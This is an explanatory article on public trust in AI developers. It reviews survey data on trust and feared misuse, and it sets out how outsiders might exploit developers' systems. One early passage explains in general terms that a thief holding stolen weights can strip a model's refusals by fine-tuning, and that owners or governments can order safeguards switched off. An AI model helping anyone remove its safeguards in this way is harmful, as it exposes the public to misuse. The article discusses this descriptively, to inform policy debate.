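# Public trust in AI developers and the fear that others will weaponise their systems

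## Who builds advanced AI, and what it means to trust them

Public trust in AI developers is people's willingness to rely on the organisations that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some doubts about these organisations concern their motives. The rest concern other people who might exploit or take control of their systems, such as criminals who trick a system into helping them, spies who steal it, governments that demand it and owners who take it over. Even a developer that is sincere about safety can lose control of its systems in any of these ways.

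Very few organisations build the strongest models (a model is the trained program at the core of an AI system), and the same ones keep appearing at the top of rankings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a common set of tests, had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on 53 points, with Meta's best model on 48. In November it placed OpenAI second with GPT-6.2 Astra and reported a small gain for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. High costs keep the field small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about three and a half times a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

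All this money buys a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust billions or trillions of these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission or knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and let customers send in requests. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them afterwards. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the leading open-weight models in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure describes general ability across many tests and may not hold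 for any particular dangerous skill. Still, it suggests that outsiders can get much of what closed developers withhold within months rather than years.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can put safeguards against harmful use between the user and the model. Training can teach the model to refuse certain requests. Separate filter programs check what goes in and what comes out, and staff monitor accounts so they can ban a customer who keeps asking for malicious software. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so a person with a private copy of the weights can use the model without them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that a malicious user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

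Almost nobody outside an AI company can judge how well it guards its model weights and maintains its safeguards. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the safety problems found in training and the results of internal tests. They also have internal models stronger than any on sale. An outside scientist would need hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat their work.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year before. Some of that drop may come from how the companies were scored, since the researchers had rewritten many of their criteria and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. But they also found that some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy and computing power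 behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averages 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies work to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest. Even companies that publish test results often leave out the detail an outsider would need to reproduce them.

Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may withhold information about training data to protect trade secrets or to make a model more secure. The case for secrecy is stronger for defences against theft, because a developer that published its full security plan would help thieves. Some of the evidence that would let the public check a developer's security would also weaken that security if published.

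### What trust is, and what can justify it

The public has to rely on AI developers it cannot inspect, which is close to the textbook meaning of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

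Trust in this sense is different from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with somebody they distrust when they have no alternative, or when a third party would punish a betrayal. Wan and colleagues cite a figure of 1.2 billion consumers who took up AI within three years, but using AI does not by itself show trust. Predictability is not enough either. Staff whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

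A party is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whether or not people trust it. Depositors, for example, may trust a failing bank or withdraw their money from a sound one. A survey can measure how far people trust a developer, but only evidence about the developer's conduct and circumstances can show whether it deserves that trust.

Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge whether someone is trustworthy mainly by ability, goodwill and integrity. Ability means skill within a particular field, so a company may excel at training models and be mediocre at catching spies. Goodwill, which they call benevolence, is the wish to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a company that consistently pursued profit at any cost would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

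A person or company can have any of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. One manager may be honest and extremely capable but feel no attachment to the employee, who would be unwise to confess a mistake to that manager. Another may be fond of the employee but not know what to say to whom in the firm, and could wreck the employee's career while trying to help. A shortfall in any one quality can undermine trust, though people sometimes trust someone who lacks part of the set. Mayer and colleagues leave open how much can be missing.

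The model of trust describes two individuals at work, where an employee can choose a mentor. It applies less directly to a company and the public, because people can be harmed through an AI system whose developer they never chose, such as a patient whose hospital shuts down when criminals use AI in a cyberattack.

The well-meaning but clumsy mentor nevertheless fits much of the fear about AI developers. A developer may sincerely intend to follow its safety policy but be unable to when someone cleverer gets into its network or someone stronger orders it to drop the policy. Keeping out the intruder is a matter of ability in the ordinary sense. Resisting the order is harder to classify, because a company that gives way to a court order, or to a shareholder with most of the votes, has not shown any lack of skill. Mayer and colleagues define ability loosely, as whatever enables a party to have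 influence in some field, which could at a stretch include the power to refuse. But that power depends largely on law, ownership and money, and rather little on the developer's character. Someone could therefore reasonably think a developer skilled, kind and honest and still decline to rely on it.

### Two people who give the same answer

Suppose two people, Maya and Tom, rate the same AI company out of five for goodwill, integrity and ability, where ability includes the power to resist attacks and pressure. Maya thinks the founders mean well and keep their promises, but she expects foreign hackers to breach the company's systems or the government to pressure the founders until they give in. She gives it four for goodwill, four for integrity and one for ability. Tom thinks the company has the best security in the industry but would sell anything to anyone. He gives it two for goodwill, two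 for integrity and five for ability.

Maya's and Tom's marks both average three. If people judge by the weakest quality instead, Maya gets one and Tom gets two. Either way, if a pollster asked how much they trust AI companies, both might well tick "not much", and the pollster would count two identical answers.

They would disagree about nearly every measure meant to win their trust. An independent test in which professional hackers failed to reach the weights might partly reassure Maya. It wouldn't reassure Tom, because security doesn't stop the company from selling access. Strict rules on whom the company may sell to would help with Tom but do little for Maya. A law that put the company under close government supervision might reassure Tom but would confirm Maya's worst fear.

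In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review mainly of American and British surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) write that researchers cannot observe trust directly and have to ask about, for example, a party's reliability, integrity or competence. They report low to middling trust in technology companies to govern AI well, but warn that results depend heavily on how questions are worded. They also complain that researchers too rarely use validated measures, which are sets of questions checked against what they are supposed to measure.

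Measuring trust in each institution separately solves only part of this problem. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) sensibly distinguish trust in AI companies from trust in government and in the technology itself. But their analysis treats trust in companies as a single predictor, on which Maya and Tom could easily score the same. A low score shows that people are wary of trusting AI companies, but not whether they fear the companies themselves or fear that others will weaponise the companies' systems.

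### Misuse, accidents and the pressure of competition

Fears like Maya's arise because AI, like much of chemistry and biology, is dual use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that writes working software can also help write malicious software, and one that summarises scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack.

Misuse is harmful use of an AI system by a person, such as a student using a chatbot to fake thesis data. It excludes harm from the system's own errors or aims. Weaponisation means using a system to attack, coerce or repress people, whether or not anyone built it for that. Police who use a model to pick out dissidents for arrest are weaponising it, even if their country's law allows it. Capture means that an outside party gains lasting control over a developer's decisions or systems, through ownership, law, pressure or infiltration. That party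 then decides what the company builds next and who gets it, whereas a thief who copies the weights leaves the developer in charge of the original.

Plenty of harm from AI involves no ill will. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that analysts tended to sort the dangers into misuse and accidents. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They thought these two categories left out a lot, including structural harm, which occurs when a technology changes the situation in which people compete, or when existing competition shapes the technology. Their historical parallel is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one reading, which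 historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and widen it.

One way to distinguish misuse, accidents and structural harms is to ask how much the risk would change if one person behaved differently. Removing a malicious user's access considerably reduces the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer makes an accident less likely. But one person's behaviour barely changes the risk of a structural harm, because the next person faces the same pressure.

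In practice the types overlap. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineers might have helped, but that the incentives also had to change.

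An AI developer's security is open to the same sort of trouble. If a company skimps on security to release a model ahead of a rival, a thief might steal the weights and use the model for fraud. The fraud is misuse, but the skimping looks more like negligence, which fits neither heading well, and the hurry behind it is structural. Bengio and colleagues treat that hurry as a general feature of the market, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious firms. This is a milder form of what Maya worries about, in which the company fails to do what it meant to do even though no one has given it an order.

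Outsiders have four main routes to a developer's systems:

- **Use:** they can sign up as customers, or break into a customer's account, and put the model to harmful work.
- **Theft or copying:** they can steal the weights, or train a model of their own on the answers that the developer's model gives.
- **Government demand:** a state can press a developer for access or for looser restrictions, the issue at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.
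- **Control from within:** an owner, an investor or an insider can gain enough power over the company to direct what it does with its models.

Safeguards mostly protect against the first of these routes, although account monitoring may also catch someone harvesting answers in bulk. They protect much less against the others. A thief with the weights can remove the model's refusals, and a government or a new owner may not need any technical skill, because either can tell the staff to switch the safeguards off.

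## How much the public trusts AI developers

Anthropic (2026), itself an AI developer, commissioned one of the largest surveys of trust in AI developers. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for a new series, the Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any body in the survey. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

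YouGov interviewed people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December, drawing them from its panel of volunteers who regularly take surveys. It built 52 samples, one each for the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. The totals ran from 232 in Alaska to 1,902 in New York. This design lets Anthropic report opinion state by state, but it puts too many people from small states into the national total. Weighting corrects for this by counting some people's answers more than others', so that the sample matches the population by state, age, gender, education and race.

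Anthropic's account of the survey doesn't give the exact trust question or the answer format, so it is hard to know how bad the 15% for AI companies is. The five percentages add up to 117, so people could evidently choose more than one body. They may have ticked names on a list or rated each body in turn. With a list, someone who thinks independent experts should decide would tick only the experts, perhaps without having any strong view of AI companies. A rating scale would have required the same person to give a view of the companies. The survey therefore shows that few Americans actively trust AI companies to decide, but not that 85% distrust them.

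*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, gives the share of Americans who agreed with each of a series of statements about US AI companies. Just 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement, so most of the 88% who didn't call the leaders trustworthy didn't call them untrustworthy either.

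### Different questions, different answers

Distrust is the majority view when pollsters offer it as an answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, in which 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses in general, which includes a supermarket that manages its stock with AI as well as the company that trained the model. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

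Other pollsters ask about the people who run technology companies. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports Pew's newest figure, from November 2026, which is that 33% of American adults have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, less than for any other group in the survey. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a poll by Generation Lab for the broadcaster CNBC, in which majorities distrusted all nine of the technology leaders named. The share who distrusted them ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and was around 75% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Lahiri doesn't mention that the respondents were all between 18 and 34, as TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports, so a reader could easily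 take these for national figures.

| Source | Date and sample | Who, and trusted to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025; 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | AI companies, to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026; 5,119 US adults | US companies, "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 59% little or no confidence |
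| Gallup | 2026; US adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
| Laughlin | 6 May 2026; 1,048 US adults | AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Distrust ahead by 14 points |
| Laughlin | March–April 2026; US adults, 700 to 5,000 a month for each brand | Leading AI brands, "to do the right thing" | On average 25% trust, 17% distrust, 58% no opinion |
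| Lahiri | Published Aug 2026; 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 | Nine technology leaders, to act responsibly | 65% to 81% distrust each |
| Ludwig | Nov 2026; US adults | Technology leaders, to act in the public's best interests | 33% confident |

Even the ranking of institutions varies between surveys. AI companies ranked below the federal government in Anthropic's survey but well above it in Laughlin's. Laughlin measured net trust, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who don't. On using AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14 and the federal government scored −28.

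The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the surveys asked about different tasks. Anthropic asked about making decisions over a technology that affects everybody, which is close to asking who should govern it. Laughlin asked whether each body can be trusted to use AI responsibly, and respondents may well have pictured a government office handing benefit claims to a chatbot. A person can think that OpenAI would use AI more competently than the tax office and still not want OpenAI to set the rules. The surveys were also six months apart, but that seems a weak explanation for a reversal of this size.

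Pew's figures fit Laughlin's order, though less neatly. In the detailed results from the Pew Research Center (2026), 33% of Americans had at least "some" confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 25% had at least "some" confidence that the US government would regulate it effectively. The two figures therefore measure confidence in different tasks.

The level of confidence in Pew's results also depends on which answers an analyst counts. Only 2% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in companies, 6% had quite a bit, and 25% had "some". An analyst could accurately report that 8% have confidence in companies, or 33% if "some" is included. Gallup counts "some" as trust, which is one reason its 27% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 15%.

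Morning Consult's tracking surveys name one brand at a time and ask whether people trust it to "do the right thing", which is the vaguest of the wordings and produces the most favourable results. Laughlin reports that leading AI brands averaged a net score of +8.5 in April 2026, only weeks before AI companies as a group scored −14 on responsible use. Part of that gap must come from what people were asked to trust the companies to do, and part from naming individual brands. People also seem to be warmer towards a product they use than towards the firm behind it, as ChatGPT scored +18 in the United States while OpenAI scored about +9.

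Many people also have no opinion of AI developers. In Laughlin's figures, 44% of Americans didn't know or had no opinion about whether to trust OpenAI, and 73% said the same of Anthropic. Researchers at Caltech found that men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to be aware of Anthropic. It is therefore a little odd that 75% of the young adults in the Generation Lab poll distrust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Young adults may know more about AI companies than their parents do, but it seems unlikely that three-quarters of them had a settled view of him. Many were probably giving their opinion of technology bosses in general.

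Trust in AI itself is separate from trust in the companies that develop it, though news stories often conflate the two. YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% of Americans trust AI and 58% trust it little or not at all. Trust also depends heavily on the task. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Trust in the companies could plausibly vary by task to a similar degree.

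Two YouGov questions from autumn 2026 show what a more precise survey would look like. YouGov put the first, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), to Americans in November. Maya, who trusts the founders' character but not their power to resist outsiders, would rate them highly, and Tom, who thinks the reverse, would rate them poorly. The second, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI) companies* (2026), was a September question for Britons about whether the companies can control their models and stop people from using them to steal confidential data. Here their answers would be reversed. Nearly every question in the table is much more like the first than the second, so the usual trust figures probably capture doubts about the companies' character better than doubts about their power to keep others out.

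Changes in question wording also make it harder to compare trust over time. The usual early baseline is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), which rests on a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. The survey measured people's confidence in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests. About half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers, and about half in the US military. Technology companies came slightly lower, and Facebook came last; more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all. Anthropic's 15% is much lower than most of these figures, but that does not necessarily mean trust has collapsed, because the 2018 question was about developing AI, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2025 question was about deciding how everyone develops and uses it.

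Surveys that repeat the same question show much smaller movements. In Pew's data, the share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both August 2024 and February 2026. Gallup's figure rose for two years before falling in 2026, and it is still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Laughlin's average for AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025 and then fell to 8.5. American trust in these companies is low and has recently dipped, but these surveys do not suggest that it has collapsed.

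### What a margin of error leaves out

Anthropic gives its national figures a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in who is surveyed. If YouGov repeated the survey many times with new people chosen in the same way, about 95% of the results would fall within 0.6 points of their average. The margin doesn't measure how far that average might be from the true figure.

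For a purely random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 98/√*n* points. With 51,993 people that comes to 0.43. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because it allows for weighting, which always costs some precision. A smaller poll shows how much. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026) rests on 1,000 YouGov interviews for a group that campaigns for tighter control of big technology companies. The weights run from 0.07 to 6.05, so the heaviest voter counts about 86 times as much as the lightest. A standard approximation divides the sample size by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 0.76:

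1,000 / (1 + 0.76²) ≈ 634

The thousand interviews are worth about 634 from a simple random sample, and the margin grows from ±3.1 points to ±3.9.

That calculation still assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Pew takes more care over this than most pollsters because it recruits its panel by random selection. But Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June 2026 survey reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The margin of error of ±1.8 points doesn't account for any differences in opinion between respondents and the other 97%.

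YouGov's panel has a further weakness, because its members volunteered. Weighting by age and education can make up for a shortage of older people without degrees, but a 70-year-old who signs up for online surveys may still think differently from one who never would. The volunteer is probably more comfortable with technology, and Anthropic found that the heaviest AI users trusted every institution more than other people did. If YouGov's panel is more trusting for this reason, true trust in AI companies could be below 15%.

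A huge sample doesn't correct for differences between people who are willing to join a survey panel and people who aren't. Suppose 15% of those willing to join trust AI companies, compared with 10% of everyone else. Interviewing ten times as many panel members would only measure the 15% more precisely.

The five-point gap between AI companies and the federal government is still far too wide to be explained by sampling error. It describes how people on YouGov's panel answered that question in late 2025. Laughlin's opposite result shows how much changing the question can change the answer, which a margin of error doesn't account for.

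### Who pays for the polls

Anthropic is unlikely to have deliberately distorted the survey, since it would have gained from a flattering result but published one that ranked AI companies last. A sponsor can still influence a survey in less obvious ways, by choosing the questions, the possible answers and the findings that lead the announcement. Anthropic follows its results with its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models, which fit the public's preference for independent experts.

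The public may actually prefer independent experts, but that option also had the most appealing name. Respondents could choose it without picturing a particular expert or employer, whereas "AI companies" and "the federal government" bring to mind real people, some of them widely disliked. Lahiri reports that only 36% of respondents in the Generation Lab poll thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI.

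Commercial pollsters have interests too. Morning Consult sells the brand tracking that makes up most of Laughlin's report, and a conclusion that distrust threatens the AI industry gives AI companies a reason to buy that tracking. Edelman, whose surveys are often cited in coverage of trust, is a public relations firm that advises companies on their reputations. These interests don't make the firms' numbers wrong, but they do make the commentary around the numbers less useful than the numbers themselves.

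Campaigners' polls often use more pointed wording. In one, Tech Oversight (2026) asked people whether the Trump administration is too close to Big Tech and often puts technology companies' interests first, or isn't too close and does what is best for the country. 54% chose the first option, 26% chose the second and 20% were unsure. The second option is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the administration keeps its distance from Big Tech but governs badly.

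A plainer question in the same poll gives a rough check on the loaded one. When asked how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all". The two questions measure different things, but the similar totals suggest that the loaded question mostly picked up existing distrust, even though the poll's sponsor had an interest in the result.

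### AI use, income, age and party

About 6% of Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in their private lives, and they trusted AI companies more than the general public did. They also trusted every other institution more, including governments, so their answers may partly reflect a trusting outlook or a comfortable position in life. They tend to be young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds like to adopt new technology early.

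Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025) found a stronger link between experience and trust in AI itself. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, people who felt that generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust AI than those who had noticed no effect. Edelman concludes that good experiences build trust, but the reverse is just as possible, since people who already trust a chatbot will use it for harder things and believe what it tells them.

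National trends suggest that using chatbots does not simply create trust in the companies that make them. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the earlier question was slightly different. Lack of confidence in companies did not fall over the same period. The new users may have been more sceptical to begin with, or good experiences with a chatbot may do little to improve its maker's reputation.

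Trust in AI companies varies more with income than with almost any other factor. In Laughlin's May survey, Americans earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. This may be because low-income Americans are more likely to expect generative AI to leave people like them behind. In Edelman's poll, 65% of them expected this, compared with 47% of high-income Americans.

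Young adults use AI more than older adults, but have recently become some of its strongest doubters. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) notes that they are the most distrustful age group. Laughlin finds that Generation Z is also the least trusting of AI brands, with a net score of 4.1, compared with 17.7 among millennials and 9.3 among baby boomers.

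Edelman's October 2025 poll seems to contradict this, since 40% of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 23% of those aged 55 and over. But Edelman asked about the technology, not the companies behind it. Its youngest group also included millennials in their early thirties, and millennials are the most trusting generation in Laughlin's figures. The interviews also took place before most of the decline that Gallup recorded. Young Americans may find AI more useful than older people do and still be angrier with the companies behind it.

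Party differences in the United States are new and have grown quickly. In August 2024, Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. These shifts offset each other, so the national total did not change. Axios (2026) reports a similar split over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

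Views of the government moved similarly. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, and the leaders of several large technology companies grew visibly closer to the new president. Much of the party gap therefore probably reflects feelings about the administration and its allies, and it could close or reverse under a different president even if the companies' security and safeguards stayed the same.

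### Trust outside the United States

People in most other countries trust AI brands more than Americans do. Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, using surveys up to the end of April 2026. Nigeria has the highest score at 80, followed by India at 73, while Brazil is at 56. The United States is at 18, Britain at 11, Australia at 7 and Canada at 3. Laughlin's table doesn't fully support his conclusion that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries, since Sweden and the Netherlands are slightly below Britain, and France and Japan are barely above the United States. The English-speaking countries stand out more clearly in the trend. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in the other countries for which Laughlin gives a change, including Britain.

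Edelman's poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries shows the same pattern for AI as a technology. In October 2025, 87% trusted it in China and 67% in Brazil, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Edelman also asked whom people trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI. In China, 83% trusted chief executives in general, compared with only 27% in the United States, where 53% trusted scientists and AI researchers.

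Some of this reflects how trusting people are in general, or how trusting they are willing to appear. Edelman (2026) averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, and scores China at 80, India at 74, the United States at 47 and Britain at 44. In China, state control of information and the risks of open criticism may also raise the figures. But general trust can't be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands scores 58 on Edelman's general measure and only 10 for ChatGPT, while South Korea scores 46 on the general measure and 47 for ChatGPT.

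People tend to trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust foreign ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, reports that an average of 54% of people across many countries trust their government to regulate AI, including 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and 37% trusted the United States.

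British opinion of AI companies is poor, but not exceptionally so. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. American brand ratings look fairly similar. Of 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, AI ranks tenth for distrust among people who know the brands, just below hard seltzers and prescription medicines and just above social media.

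The most often quoted worldwide figure, from Edelman, is that 53% of people trust AI companies. Fudzilla's *AI firms lose trust* (2024) reported it on 7 March 2024 as a fall from 61% five years earlier, alongside a drop from 50% to 35% in the United States. The 53% is probably three years old by now, because Edelman did the interviews for its 2024 report in November 2023. The same article puts trust in AI firms at 38% among Democrats, 25% among independents and 24% among Republicans, but these can't average to the US figure of 35% unless nearly four in five respondents were Democrats.

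Newer Edelman data don't include an updated figure to replace the 53%. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026. Americans trusted them about 30 points less than the Chinese did. The gap was wider for AI companies, though Jones gives no percentage for them. Trust in AI itself has risen since November 2023, by 14 points in Brazil and 10 in Britain but only 2 in the United States.

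## Which misuse by outsiders people fear

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting against human wishes. How misuse compares with other worries, such as job loss, depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In the survey that put trust in AI companies at 15%, Anthropic also asked respondents to mark which of 20 listed harms concerned them personally and to rate their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss led with 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself) with 56% and misinformation with 52%.

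Anthropic lists criminal use and surveillance among the most common fears after those three, and reports that people also cited terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The text of its announcement gives no percentages for criminal use, surveillance or terrorism, but each must lie between 27% and 50%. Anthropic says most people were "not worried" about all but three of the harms, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is the share who feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the least common fear of the 20, which The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* puts at 27%. Anthropic counted anyone at least "somewhat worried", so these shares may include many people with only mild concern.

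### How high misuse ranks

Misuse ranks higher in a smaller study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the researchers collected 16 common worries, mostly from the internet, and in October 2025 showed them one at a time, in random order, to 403 people in the United States. Participants rated each worry from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation had the highest average, scams and manipulation came second, and authoritarian control, meaning surveillance and repression by regimes or other powerful bodies, came third. Job loss was fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, and superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in every field, thirteenth.

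The sample was so small that chance could explain many of the gaps between neighbouring worries. The top three are clearly above the bottom twelve, but job loss may belong with the top three. Superintelligence ranked low but still averaged more than 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". The researchers also tested whether frightening detail pushes the scores up. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry, while the other half also read a longer description with examples, such as criminals who clone a child's voice and ring the parents for money. The average was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be chance.

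Misinformation is hard to classify in these lists because it covers both accidents and misuse, from a chatbot inventing a court case to a propaganda office faking a video of a candidate. Clearer Thinking's definition was about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and swarms of bots posing as people, so its participants were mostly rating deliberate deception.

For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Civiqs asked Americans to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe, then sorted 4,565 answers into eleven categories. The largest, with 21%, was misinformation, mistakes and false output, and most of those answers were about AI getting facts wrong. Malicious use by bad actors came second with 14%, followed by lack of control and regulation with 12%. Job loss got 9% and AI becoming autonomous got 8%.

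Civiqs put deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud in a separate category, with another 8%. Adding this to malicious use gives 22%, which would narrowly lead the list. That total slightly overstates the fear of misuse, since some people in the deepfake category only disliked not knowing whether a picture was real. But it also misses some of that fear, because some answers about misinformation mention people spreading it. Americans seem to call AI unsafe about as often because someone might abuse it as because it makes mistakes.

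Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a poll by a progressive research group in early October 2026, in which misuse was the top concern. Three-quarters of Americans were concerned about bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, and 72% about fake content flooding the internet. Yet 67% also found it appealing that AI could detect cyberattacks and other security threats, about the same share as for medical advances. At least 42% must have been both concerned about misuse by bad actors and drawn to AI's use in detecting threats, since 75% and 67% add up to 142%. People evidently understand that the same skill can serve attackers and defenders.

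Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, when American adults were asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

| Source | How people answered | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated 20 harms; share at least somewhat worried | Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each between 27% and 50% | 27% |
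| Travis M. | Rated 16 worries from 0 to 4; ranked by average | Scams 2nd, authoritarian control 3rd, autonomous weapons 6th | Superintelligence 13th |
| Civiqs | Wrote their own answer; one category each | Malicious use 14%, deepfakes and fraud 8% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Chose between two dangers | 52% | 33% |

### Why the order changes with the question

The same opinions can produce different rankings of fears, depending on how a survey asks about them. Suppose a hundred people all rate their worry about scams at 3 out of 4. Sixty of them rate job loss at 4, and the other forty, who have retired, rate it at 0. Scams would lead by 3.0 to 2.4 in a study that compares average ratings, like Clearer Thinking's. They would also lead by Anthropic's method, which counts everyone who is at least somewhat worried, by a hundred to sixty. But if a pollster asks each person for their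 single biggest worry, job loss leads by sixty to forty.

Dangers that nearly everyone takes seriously therefore rank high in averages and "at least somewhat worried" totals, while questions that allow only one answer favour dangers that a large group puts above all others. Civiqs's 14% and Navigator's 75% can both be right for the same reason. A person who wrote to Civiqs about a chatbot's mistakes may be just as afraid of hackers, but only the strongest concern in each answer was recorded.

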